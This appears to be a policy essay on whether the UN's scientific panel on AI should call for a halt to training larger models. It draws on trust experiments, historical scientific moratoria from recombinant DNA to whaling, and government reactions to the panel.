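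Panel members would probably disagree about whether to call for a halt. *Advocacy defending science or destroying it* reports interviews with 47 climate scientists. Some feared that advocacy would invite accusations of bias, while others thought that warning the public was a duty and protected the credibility of science. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a survey in which 29 percent of scientists said they engaged in advocacy and 58 percent were willing to. A panel of forty drawn from such a population would include people who refused to sign. None of the experiments measured whether colleagues resign after a controversial statement or whether companies stop sharing data.

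Panel members who work for AI companies might also lose credibility if they signed a call to halt and then returned to work at companies that were training larger models. In research by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, which van Sebille and colleagues summarise, climate scientists lost much of their credibility when readers learned that they used a lot of energy themselves. Signatures from AI company employees would otherwise be especially persuasive, but readers would ask why they had stayed in their jobs.

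### An experiment with a panel report

Researchers could test the claim about neutrality directly by giving people the same panel report with or without a call to halt. The report should come from a fictional panel, because a false call in the UN panel's name could leak and mislead governments. The researchers should tell participants afterwards that they made up the panel and its report. Each participant would read a two-page summary with the same findings and one of five endings.

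| Ending | Text after the findings | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Findings only | None | The starting point for comparison |
| Conditional finding | "If governments require proof of control before training, they will have to suspend the largest training runs." | Whether conditional wording protects a panel |
| Mild recommendation | "Governments should require companies to report serious incidents." | The cost of recommending anything |
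| Call to halt | "Governments should suspend the largest training runs." | The cost of calling for a halt |
| Chair's own call | The same call, from the chair "in a personal capacity" | Whether a chair's advocacy affects the panel |

Beforehand, participants would say whether they favoured a halt and whether they expected scientific panels to give advice. Afterwards, they would judge the accuracy of a finding that appeared word for word in every version, such as "No developer has shown that it can reliably stop its most capable agents". This is a better measure than a general question about trust because defenders of neutrality predict that opponents of a halt would start to dispute the evidence. Participants would also choose whether to get their next briefing from the panel, an AI company or a government agency, much as Zhang let people choose their source on vaccines.

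The result that matters most is the one among people who oppose a halt, and the researchers would need enough of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two endings, at the 5 percent significance level, they would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

opponents for each ending, or 1,960 for all five. If a quarter of the public opposed a halt, they would have to recruit about 7,840 people, not quite twice as many as Zhang did.

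A second sample should be diplomats and civil servants who work on AI, from as many countries as possible. These officials would also say whether they would cite the report in a briefing for their minister. Officials are hard to recruit, so the researchers might have to drop three of the endings and compare only the findings with the call to halt. With 100 officials in each group, the smallest difference the researchers could detect with the same reliability would be 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.40 standard deviations. They would detect a loss of trust as large as Nature's among Trump supporters but could easily miss one as small as Dr Wilson's. They also could not learn how the American or Chinese government would respond, since an official's answer to a questionnaire does not commit a government.

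Three months later, participants would receive a second report from the same panel. Half of those who had read a call to halt would read another, and the rest would read only findings. The researchers could then see whether trust recovered when the panel went back to reporting only findings, and whether a second call reduced trust more or less than the first.

If opponents of a halt accepted the shared finding as readily with the call as without it, the argument from neutrality would be much weaker. If they rejected the finding after both the call and the mild recommendation, the General Assembly would have good reason to keep its ban on all prescriptions. If they rejected it only after the call, governments could let a panel make ordinary recommendations but still bar it from calling for a halt. If a conditional finding reduced acceptance as much as the call did, that would suggest that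 careful wording cannot keep a panel neutral.

The researchers should also ask whether the call made anyone more favourable to a halt. Nature's endorsement barely changed opinions of the candidates, and in van Sebille's study, readers felt no more called to act by the advocate than by the neutral professor. A panel would need some such benefit to weigh against any loss of trust.

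## What followed when scientific bodies called for a halt

Biologists have asked for work to stop several times since 1974. These cases offer evidence that experiments on trust cannot, about whether anyone would stop work because scientists asked them to. At least one request met with full compliance, while another did not prevent the birth of gene-edited children. In two other cases, the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals and the ban on commercial whaling, governments made the decision, with advice from scientific committees.

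### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to other DNA, and a colleague worried that such hybrids might get into bacteria and infect laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off further work with the hybrids, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

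After scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA, its president turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

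The committee acted officially for a division of the Academy's National Research Council, but it could not forbid anything. The eleven signatories of its letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had just carried out the first gene-cloning experiments, so they were asking their own laboratories to stop. The two were not on the committee at first, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that they decided to sign the letter together.

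Many scientists protested the halt, but the National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violations became known.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. The lowest level required laboratory coats and banned eating and smoking at the bench, while the highest required air locks and a shower on the way out. The participants also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer some experiments, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

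In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. It paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money, so it could enforce the guidelines without a law. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a standing committee of EMBO, an organisation of molecular biologists, took on similar work in Europe.

Within a few years, experience showed that the committee had stopped research over minimal dangers. This did little harm to its members' reputations, and Berg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the halt a mistake. The scientists also lost some control over the alarm they had raised. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

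A scientific body can evidently survive a false alarm. It helped that the committee had been open about how little it knew, and that scientists reviewed the halt within months. It also helped that the halt caused little disruption, since it delayed a few kinds of experiment in a field with no products to sell.

### Heritable genome editing

Forty years later, biologists faced a similar decision about CRISPR, a tool that makes it fairly easy to alter chosen genes. If doctors use it on an embryo, the resulting person can pass the changes on to descendants. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate followed the same course as in the 1970s, from informal discussions to a published call for a ban and then a large conference.

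American, British and Chinese science academies organised the conference, an international summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee stated that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved questions of safety and there was broad societal consensus that it was appropriate. The committee avoided the word "moratorium" but effectively recommended one, since no government could consistently accept the statement and go ahead anyway.

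In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Neither of the summit's conditions had been met. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

He had hidden the work from most of his colleagues, so firmer wording might not have stopped him. But the academies' position had also become less clear by then. In a passage reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, Eric Lander and others note that some commentators thought later statements, including a 2017 report from the US academies, weakened the demand for societal consensus. If a body sets conditions without calling them a moratorium, it can relax them with almost no one noticing.

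In March 2019, Lander, Baylis and colleagues' *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* called on governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period of perhaps five years. Its 18 signatories came from seven countries and included Lander, a geneticist, the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg. They spoke only for themselves. Governments would "voluntarily commit" to the arrangement, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. After the fixed period, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally and found broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

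Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, did not sign. The Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019) reports that she preferred the academies' efforts to develop international standards. David Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and chaired the 2015 summit, but he disliked the word "moratorium" because he associated it with rigid rules. Hardly any of these scientists thought clinical use should go ahead, so they disagreed mostly about how to oppose it. Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* even lists the American academies and the Royal Society as supporters of the call.

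The academies then convened an international commission, which reported in September 2020. It concluded that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably, which they could not yet do. It also described which uses might come first, beginning with serious diseases caused by a single gene, and proposed a standing international panel of scientists to report whether the technical requirements had been met. An AI panel would have a similar role if governments set pause conditions, except that here scientists had also proposed the conditions.

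Apart from He's experiment, which led to three births, nobody is known to have produced edited children. The calls for a halt may be only part of the reason, since Baylis and others counted 75 countries in 2020 that barred such pregnancies, and many of those laws were older than CRISPR. The question is also still open. In May 2025 three scientific societies asked for a ten-year moratorium, and the same year American start-ups announced plans to work on embryo editing. The academies kept enough authority to hold a third summit in 2023, so neither their cautious wording nor He's defiance of it seems to have weakened them much.

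### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against trying.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. They thought safeguards would not be enough, because once someone had built a weakened version, others could fairly easily repair it. Most of the group had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

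"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in Science in 2024, recommended that research aimed at creating mirror organisms "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also said that no one should be allowed to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, could continue. The scientists who wrote the paper had no government mandate and wrote as individuals.

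The 38 scientists did not use the word "moratorium", but others soon described their paper as a call for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), written for American legislators, does so, as does *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal, from France's national research organisation. If an AI panel left out the word to avoid controversy, its report would probably be described the same way.

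Researchers seem to have complied. Two of the signatories wrote in 2025, in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, that as far as their team knew, all work aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a similar appeal at a meeting at Asilomar. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise knew of no active projects in July 2026. However, mirror bacteria are easy to give up while they are 10 to 30 years away, and the halt will only be seriously tested if the technology becomes cheap.

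Institutions have responded with varying degrees of caution:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, urged governments in March 2026 to create a global forum and define "red lines".
- The World Health Organization, in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), described the risks and quoted the scientists' recommendation without adding one of its own.
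- The British research funder UKRI added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

A biosecurity expert told *The Biologist* he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. In November 2026 the research organisation RAND was still trying to give officials a shared set of facts in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) and described the policy discussion as "emerging".

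Some scientists think the warning came too early. At a workshop of the US National Academies, one view was that it was "currently premature" to identify measures to reduce the risk, and another was that experts needed research to narrow their disagreements about it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the scientists who issued the 2024 warning, had requested the workshop. Having a separate body examine the evidence was sensible, but the workshop would have been more independent if someone else had requested it.

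People who want limits also disagree about where to set them. WHO reports that some scientists would ban mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Drug researchers might want to use these ribosomes to make mirror molecules. Governments deciding which AI capability should trigger a pause would have a similar problem, because the most dangerous capability may also be useful.

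### Ozone and whales

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, is the best example of scientists contributing to a halt without calling for one. Governments agreed to halve production of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases Rowland and Molina had warned about. They also agreed to convene expert panels and to reassess the controls at least every four years.

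The 1989 scientific assessment found that the Antarctic ozone hole would persist even if every country obeyed the Montreal Protocol. Returning the ozone there to its earlier level would require a complete halt to emissions of CFCs and several related chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Two years later they moved the deadline forward to 1996 for developed countries, while developing countries had until 2010. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

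The panels did not achieve this alone. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in 1988, after another scientific review, to stop making them. Richer countries also paid for much of the change in poorer ones. The panels have kept their standing and still advise the treaty's members. The panel on technology and economics also recommends how much of a banned chemical governments should exempt for uses that have no substitute.

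In the case of whaling, governments adopted a halt that their scientists had not recommended. In 1972 a UN conference asked for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. According to *Whither Whaling?* (Gambell, 1992), the International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 member governments, at first declined because it preferred to regulate each species and stock separately. Its Scientific Committee also saw no scientific case for banning the hunting of all whale species.

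Before a vote in Brighton on a sperm whale ban, the committee had recommended a catch of zero for most oceans. The ban failed because it needed 75 percent of the vote and received 70 percent, 14 votes to 6. Other stocks had looser rules. Holt, in *Dealing in whales*, recalls that if scientists could detect no trend in a stock's numbers, the rules provisionally treated it as stable and let hunters keep taking their average past catch. For minke whales in the north-east Atlantic, that average was 1,790 a year.

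Many countries that did not hunt whales then joined the commission. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend all commercial whaling from 1986. The Scientific Committee had not recommended this. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S* points out that the committee distinguished the bowhead, which it considered the most endangered, from the minke, the only whale that fleets still hunted commercially in the Antarctic.

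The whaling ban worked fairly well. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) reports that the vast majority of countries have stopped whaling, and quotes a campaigner who credits the ban with saving the great whales from extinction. A few countries never complied fully. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, Norway lodged an objection and kills more than 500 minke whales a year, while Japan hunted under a scientific exemption until it left the International Whaling Commission in 2019.

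The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee spent years developing a cautious method for setting catch limits. When the commission refused to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A scientific committee can therefore stay within its mandate and still lose influence if governments have already made up their minds.

| Case | Who called for or decided on the halt | Who complied | Effect on the scientists' standing |
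|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Temporary committee of a national academy, 1974 | Apparently everyone | Little harm, though the danger proved minimal |
| Heritable genome editing | Summit organisers, 2015; 18 individuals, 2019 | Nearly everyone; one researcher produced three children | Little visible change |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 individuals, 2024 | Apparently everyone, but nobody can build them yet | Too early to tell |
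| Ozone | Governments, informed by standing panels | Nearly all producers | High |
| Whaling | Governments, without a recommendation from their standing committee | Most whaling countries | Weakened when governments ignored later advice |

### Temporary groups and standing panels

The best-known calls to halt biological research came from groups that formed to make them. Such a group does not have to publish another report next year, so it risks little if a government takes offence. It also contains only people who agree with the call. Doudna could leave her name off the 2019 appeal instead of blocking it. The UN's AI panel cannot leave out members who disagree.

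For the same reason, readers learn less from a temporary group's unanimity. Organisers can always find 18 scientists who support a moratorium, but if 36 members of an existing panel of 40 supported one, that would be much stronger evidence of what experts think. The mirror bacteria group is a partial exception, because most of its members changed their minds.

Temporary status cannot be the whole explanation, because some standing bodies also call for halts. UNESCO's bioethics committee dates from 1993, and its members are independent experts. In October 2015, two months before the Washington summit, it called for a moratorium on editing the human germline, NDTV reported. UN News (2015) quoted its warning that the alternative could "renew eugenics". The committee has now made a similar recommendation about mirror life. ICES has also advised governments, year after year, to catch no fish from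 some stocks.

These bodies can do so because their mandates permit recommendations. UNESCO's committee exists to give ethical advice, which governments discuss in their own committee. The General Assembly could give its AI panel the same freedom without making it temporary. Still, the example is only mildly encouraging for supporters of a call. UNESCO's committee seems to have lost no standing by asking for a moratorium in 2015, but governments have little reason to attack a body whose advice they ignore, and the request did not prevent He Jiankui's experiment.

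Standing bodies have been most useful after a halt began. Berg's committee asked for the halt, while NIH and EMBO committees wrote the rules that replaced it and revised them as evidence came in. Scientists could divide the work on AI in the same way. A temporary group could call for a halt, and the UN panel could then report on whether the reasons for it still held. The panel would be better placed to do this if it had not called for the halt itself, though some of its members could join the temporary group as individuals.

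### How closely AI resembles these cases

An AI halt compares most favourably with earlier cases in the small number of companies that would have to stop. There are perhaps fewer of them than there were laboratories able to do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Most of the world's CFCs also came from very few companies.

Far more money is at stake in AI than in mirror-cell research. The Congressional Research Service found two American grants for mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million together. Four American technology companies spent about 100,000 times as much in 2025, roughly $400 billion, on data centres and other investments, much of it for AI. Researchers did not always follow even the recombinant DNA rules once profits were in sight. In 1977 a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results.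 NIH could threaten to cut off a laboratory's funding, but no public agency pays for the largest AI models. Governments would need laws, or control over the supply of chips, to have the same influence.

It is hard to say whether a halt would be easier to verify for AI than for biology. A biologist can edit an embryo in a small room, as He Jiankui did, while the largest AI training runs need huge data centres that satellites can see. But an inspector outside the building cannot tell whether the machines inside are training a new model or running an old one. CFCs were easier to police because they end up in the air, where outsiders can measure them, while AI training leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

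Governments might also doubt that a temporary halt would end on time. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments ended roughly on schedule, but flu researchers who announced a 60-day halt to certain bird flu experiments in 2012 continued it for about a year. The whaling commission promised to reassess its ban by 1990, and the ban is still in force. A company told to stop training for six months would have reason to plan for a longer halt, and therefore to resist it more strongly.

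A call to pause AI development has already failed. In an open letter in March 2023, Bengio and others asked for a six-month pause, but none of the leading companies announced that it would observe it. Elon Musk, who also signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI the same year. The letter did not come from a scientific panel, so it is weak evidence of how companies would respond to one. But its signatories were mainly asking other people to stop, as most members of the two AI panels would be.

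When Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, they could stop their own work that day. Members of the UN panel who work for technology companies could sign a call to halt AI development, but their employers would still decide whether to stop training.

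## Whether neutrality keeps governments and panel members together

Ressa called the UN panel's report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing. Governments' votes and statements provide a partial test of that claim. The United States opposed the panel less than six months after letting the General Assembly create it, although the panel recommends nothing. Almost every other government that voted supported the panel, and some later asked it for recommendations.

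### Two votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on the AI panel, without a vote in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. Denmark welcomed the consensus on behalf of the European Union. The United States could have demanded a vote on the panel but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded one on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

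On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way", as Newsday (2026) reported.

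A stricter rule against recommendations would not have answered any of these objections, because the panel has no power to regulate and its mandate already bars it from telling anyone to slow down. Eight days after the vote, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). A government that takes this view will object to a UN panel on AI whether or not the panel gives advice.

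Ukraine's representative supported the panel but abstained because of an objection to the Russian member, citing that member's links to Russian state institutions. This objection was also unrelated to recommendations.

### American withdrawal from other neutral bodies

The United States has also pulled back from two other bodies that recommend no policy. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report names the US Department of Commerce. The US government commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. It gave no public reason, so it may have disliked the content or wanted fewer international commitments.

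The other body is the IPCC. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity among them. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the administration accused many of the 66 of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

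Reports that the United States left the IPCC that month are roughly right. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) says the IPCC has no formal exit procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government leaves by no longer participating, and the United States had stayed away for most of a year. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC session for the first time since 1988. It missed another in October and paid nothing to the IPCC that year.

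| Body | Governments' say over the text | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | None | Let the founding resolution pass in 2025, then voted against the members in 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Their nominees comment on drafts | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 edition |
| IPCC | They approve summaries line by line | Stopped attending in 2025 and ordered withdrawal in 2026 |

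The United States left the IPCC even though the IPCC makes no recommendations and gave it far more control over the text than either AI panel did. It has stayed in the International Maritime Organization, which makes binding rules for shipping. Carbon Brief reports that in 2025, shortly before the United States left the IPCC, the administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators who backed the organisation's plan to cut ships' emissions, and the members postponed the plan, as the administration wanted. One comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the ban on recommendations had little to do with the decision to leave the IPCC.

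The longer record better supports the idea that neutrality keeps governments involved. The United States attended every IPCC session for 37 years, under presidents of both parties. It cut off the IPCC's funding in 2017, during Trump's first term, but its delegates still came to argue about coal in 2018, and the funding later resumed. No one knows whether they would have kept coming if the IPCC had demanded an end to coal.

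### What other governments want from the panel

On 19 June 2026, two weeks before the panel published its *Preliminary Report*, governments had a chance to tell the co-chairs what they wanted. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows that the governments did not agree.

India wanted the panel to avoid becoming "a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription". Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role, and Russia expected a "politically neutral" text strictly limited to non-military AI. But Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and India had endorsed the G77 statement a minute or two before warning against prescription. China called for both scientific neutrality and "practical, effective, and actionable"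 recommendations in the same speech.

The recommendations that the developing countries had in mind make these positions easier to reconcile. The G77 asked about technology transfer, financing, and access to data and infrastructure. China wanted guidance on building countries' capacity to use AI, and its ambassador spoke on the same theme in Geneva in July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). It seems that many governments would welcome or resist a prescription depending on whether it helped them.

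A call to halt would probably fall into the second group. The organisers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that has spent two years asking for more AI could easily suspect that the countries already ahead wanted to stay ahead, even though a halt to training more capable models need not stop a clinic in Kampala from using existing ones.

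Some European governments were more interested in how the panel would raise an alarm. The EU and Britain each asked how the panel, without exceeding its mandate, would tell governments that its findings warranted action. France urged the members not to be afraid of "sounding the warning bell". Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel, and later told journalists the same.

Most of those who commented on the report welcomed it. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a Chinese research centre, praised its "unity and cohesion" and approved of its leaving policy solutions to others. This is evidence of what some Chinese specialists think, but only indirect evidence of what their government thinks. At the Dialogue in Geneva, the EU stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline,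 according to Tanner and colleagues. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations. A White House adviser in the American delegation spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI, five months after her government had called the Dialogue an overreach.

China's leaders may also be more open to alarming findings than its diplomats' speeches suggest. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that wants governments to coordinate on AI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Xi did not call for a halt, and a consensus-based framework would give every government a chance to block one.

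### How forty members agree

The panel's consensus is looser than the word implies. According to a disclaimer in the *Preliminary Report*, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member "is expected to endorse every single point" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). The members met for three days in Madrid in April 2026 and held more than 60 online meetings, most of them in seven working groups on subjects from economics to child safety.

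In Madrid, the panel's members discussed what to do if one member's strong disagreement with a finding stalled the whole report. Bengio told the General Assembly that they had decided to let each member choose whether to sign off on the finished text. Anyone who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not veto the majority's view. When the writing ended, every member read the full text and signed off on it.

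Ressa said that agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues, but the members were agreeing about evidence, and agreeing on a halt would also depend on their values. Members who read the same study can come to accept the same finding, and discussion usually helps, but they could discuss their values for years without getting any closer.

Suppose the General Assembly has lifted the ban on recommendations and the panel's 40 members are drafting a call for a halt. Each member would sign any statement up to a certain strength, but nothing stronger.

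| Statement | Members for whom this is the limit | Members who would sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about the risk | 4 | 40 |
| Conditional finding about a halt | 8 | 36 |
| Mild recommendation, such as incident reporting | 12 | 28 |
| Halt to some kinds of training | 10 | 16 |
| Halt to all training of more capable models | 6 | 6 |

If the panel required nine-tenths of its members to support every sentence, it would publish the conditional finding. If it required only two-thirds, or 27 members, it would publish the mild recommendation. Under both rules, the 16 members who wanted a halt would sign something much weaker, and readers would not learn that they had wanted more. The published text would be a floor, as Ressa said of the panel's findings.

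The 16 could try to win over another 11 and publish the call with 13 dissents. The panel's rules would allow this, since nobody has a veto, but governments would look at who the 13 were. The panel has two American and two Chinese members. If all four dissented, the two governments that matter most for a halt could each say that their own experts had rejected it.

Members who opposed a call for a halt might resign if the panel made one, but the option of a recorded dissent makes that less likely, because they can disagree and stay. Members have also promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government. Still, a recorded dissent is little protection for someone whose government or employer is furious about the headline, and some might prefer to leave. A panel could also lose members by staying silent. Philip Hammond resigned as chair of the whaling commission's scientific committee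 because governments had ignored its work, and an AI expert who expected a catastrophe might leave a panel that would not say what should be done about it.

The International AI Safety Report could more easily call for a halt, because its writers do not have to represent every region. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures* tells the chair to seek consensus in disputes, but gives the chair the final decision on who joins the writing group. Bengio, as chair, could in principle assemble a team that agreed on a halt. The governments that back the report could then decline to put their names to it, as the United States did in 2026.

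### Money, appointments and the mandate

The UN panel's members are individuals, so a government cannot leave it as it could leave a treaty. Governments also have no say over its text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a separate advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes and change the wording by a two-thirds vote, partly to encourage "political buy-in", but the General Assembly did not create one. A government that objected to a call for a halt would therefore have to use blunter means.

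The first is money. The *Preliminary Report* lists four donors, without giving amounts: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. In his June briefing, Bengio asked member states to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid. The United States is not on the list, so it has no donation to withdraw. It has some indirect influence, because three United Nations University staff help the panel edit and draft, and the university is one of the 66 organisations that Trump ordered his government to stop supporting.

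The IPCC's experience suggests that a panel can survive the loss of a large donor, at least for a while. The United States has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, according to Carbon Brief. When the United States stopped contributing in 2017, other countries paid more. But by October 2025 the IPCC was warning of an "accelerating decline" in contributions. The AI panel has only four donors, so it would have fewer others to turn to if one took offence and stopped contributing.

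Those donors also have to consider their relations with the United States. In June 2026 Germany joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. So did Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations on resolution 79/325 with Spain, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Governments can support the UN panel and belong to Pax Silica while the panel only describes AI. If the panel called for a halt, the United States might make them choose between the two, as it made governments choose over the shipping plan.

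The second means is appointments. The current members' terms end on 11 February 2029. When the General Assembly appoints their successors, governments could replace outspoken members with more cautious ones without mentioning a halt. Members who hoped to be reappointed would know this when they voted.

Governments may reconsider the panel's mandate in the UN General Assembly's eighty-second session, which starts in September 2027. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, so a call in that report to halt AI development would reach governments four months before they could rewrite the panel's terms.

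Abolishing the panel would be difficult. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of those voting. If the 119 governments that voted for or against the members in February 2026 voted again, 58 of the panel's 117 supporters would have to change sides. Even if all 72 absent governments voted against the panel, 22 supporters would still have to switch. The G77, however, has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If it voted as a bloc, it could end the panel, narrow its mandate or confine its next report to capacity-building, whatever the richer countries wanted. The panel therefore most needs to keep the support of developing countries, which are asking for more AI.

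Governments could also weaken the panel by doing nothing. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. If governments let it lapse after May 2027, the panel would have no regular meeting to present its work at. Bengio tells people who want recommendations that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that answer would no longer hold. China meanwhile offers its own new forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to by July 2026.

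### How much a call would put at risk

Supporters of a call can argue that the panel has already lost the support of the United States despite staying neutral. Because 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is there, they can also argue that keeping everyone else's support will not produce a halt.

But the United States is still partly involved. It sent a speaker to Geneva, and two American scientists sit on the panel. Even in the IPCC, which the government has abandoned, 55 authors of the current assessment work at American institutions. Governments also change their minds. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s, returned, left again, returned in 2023 and announced another departure in 2025. A later administration would find it easier to support a panel that had described American AI than one that had told American companies to stop building it.

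A call for a halt would also strengthen the current US administration's case against the panel. In February its diplomat accused the UN of wanting to stifle a technology in which the United States leads. The panel's defenders could truthfully reply that it had no such purpose, but they could no longer do so if it called for a halt. Because China has only 15 percent of that computing power, a halt to the largest training runs would mainly affect American companies. Officials who already suspected authoritarian influence over the panel would take Xi's remarks about loss of control as confirmation.

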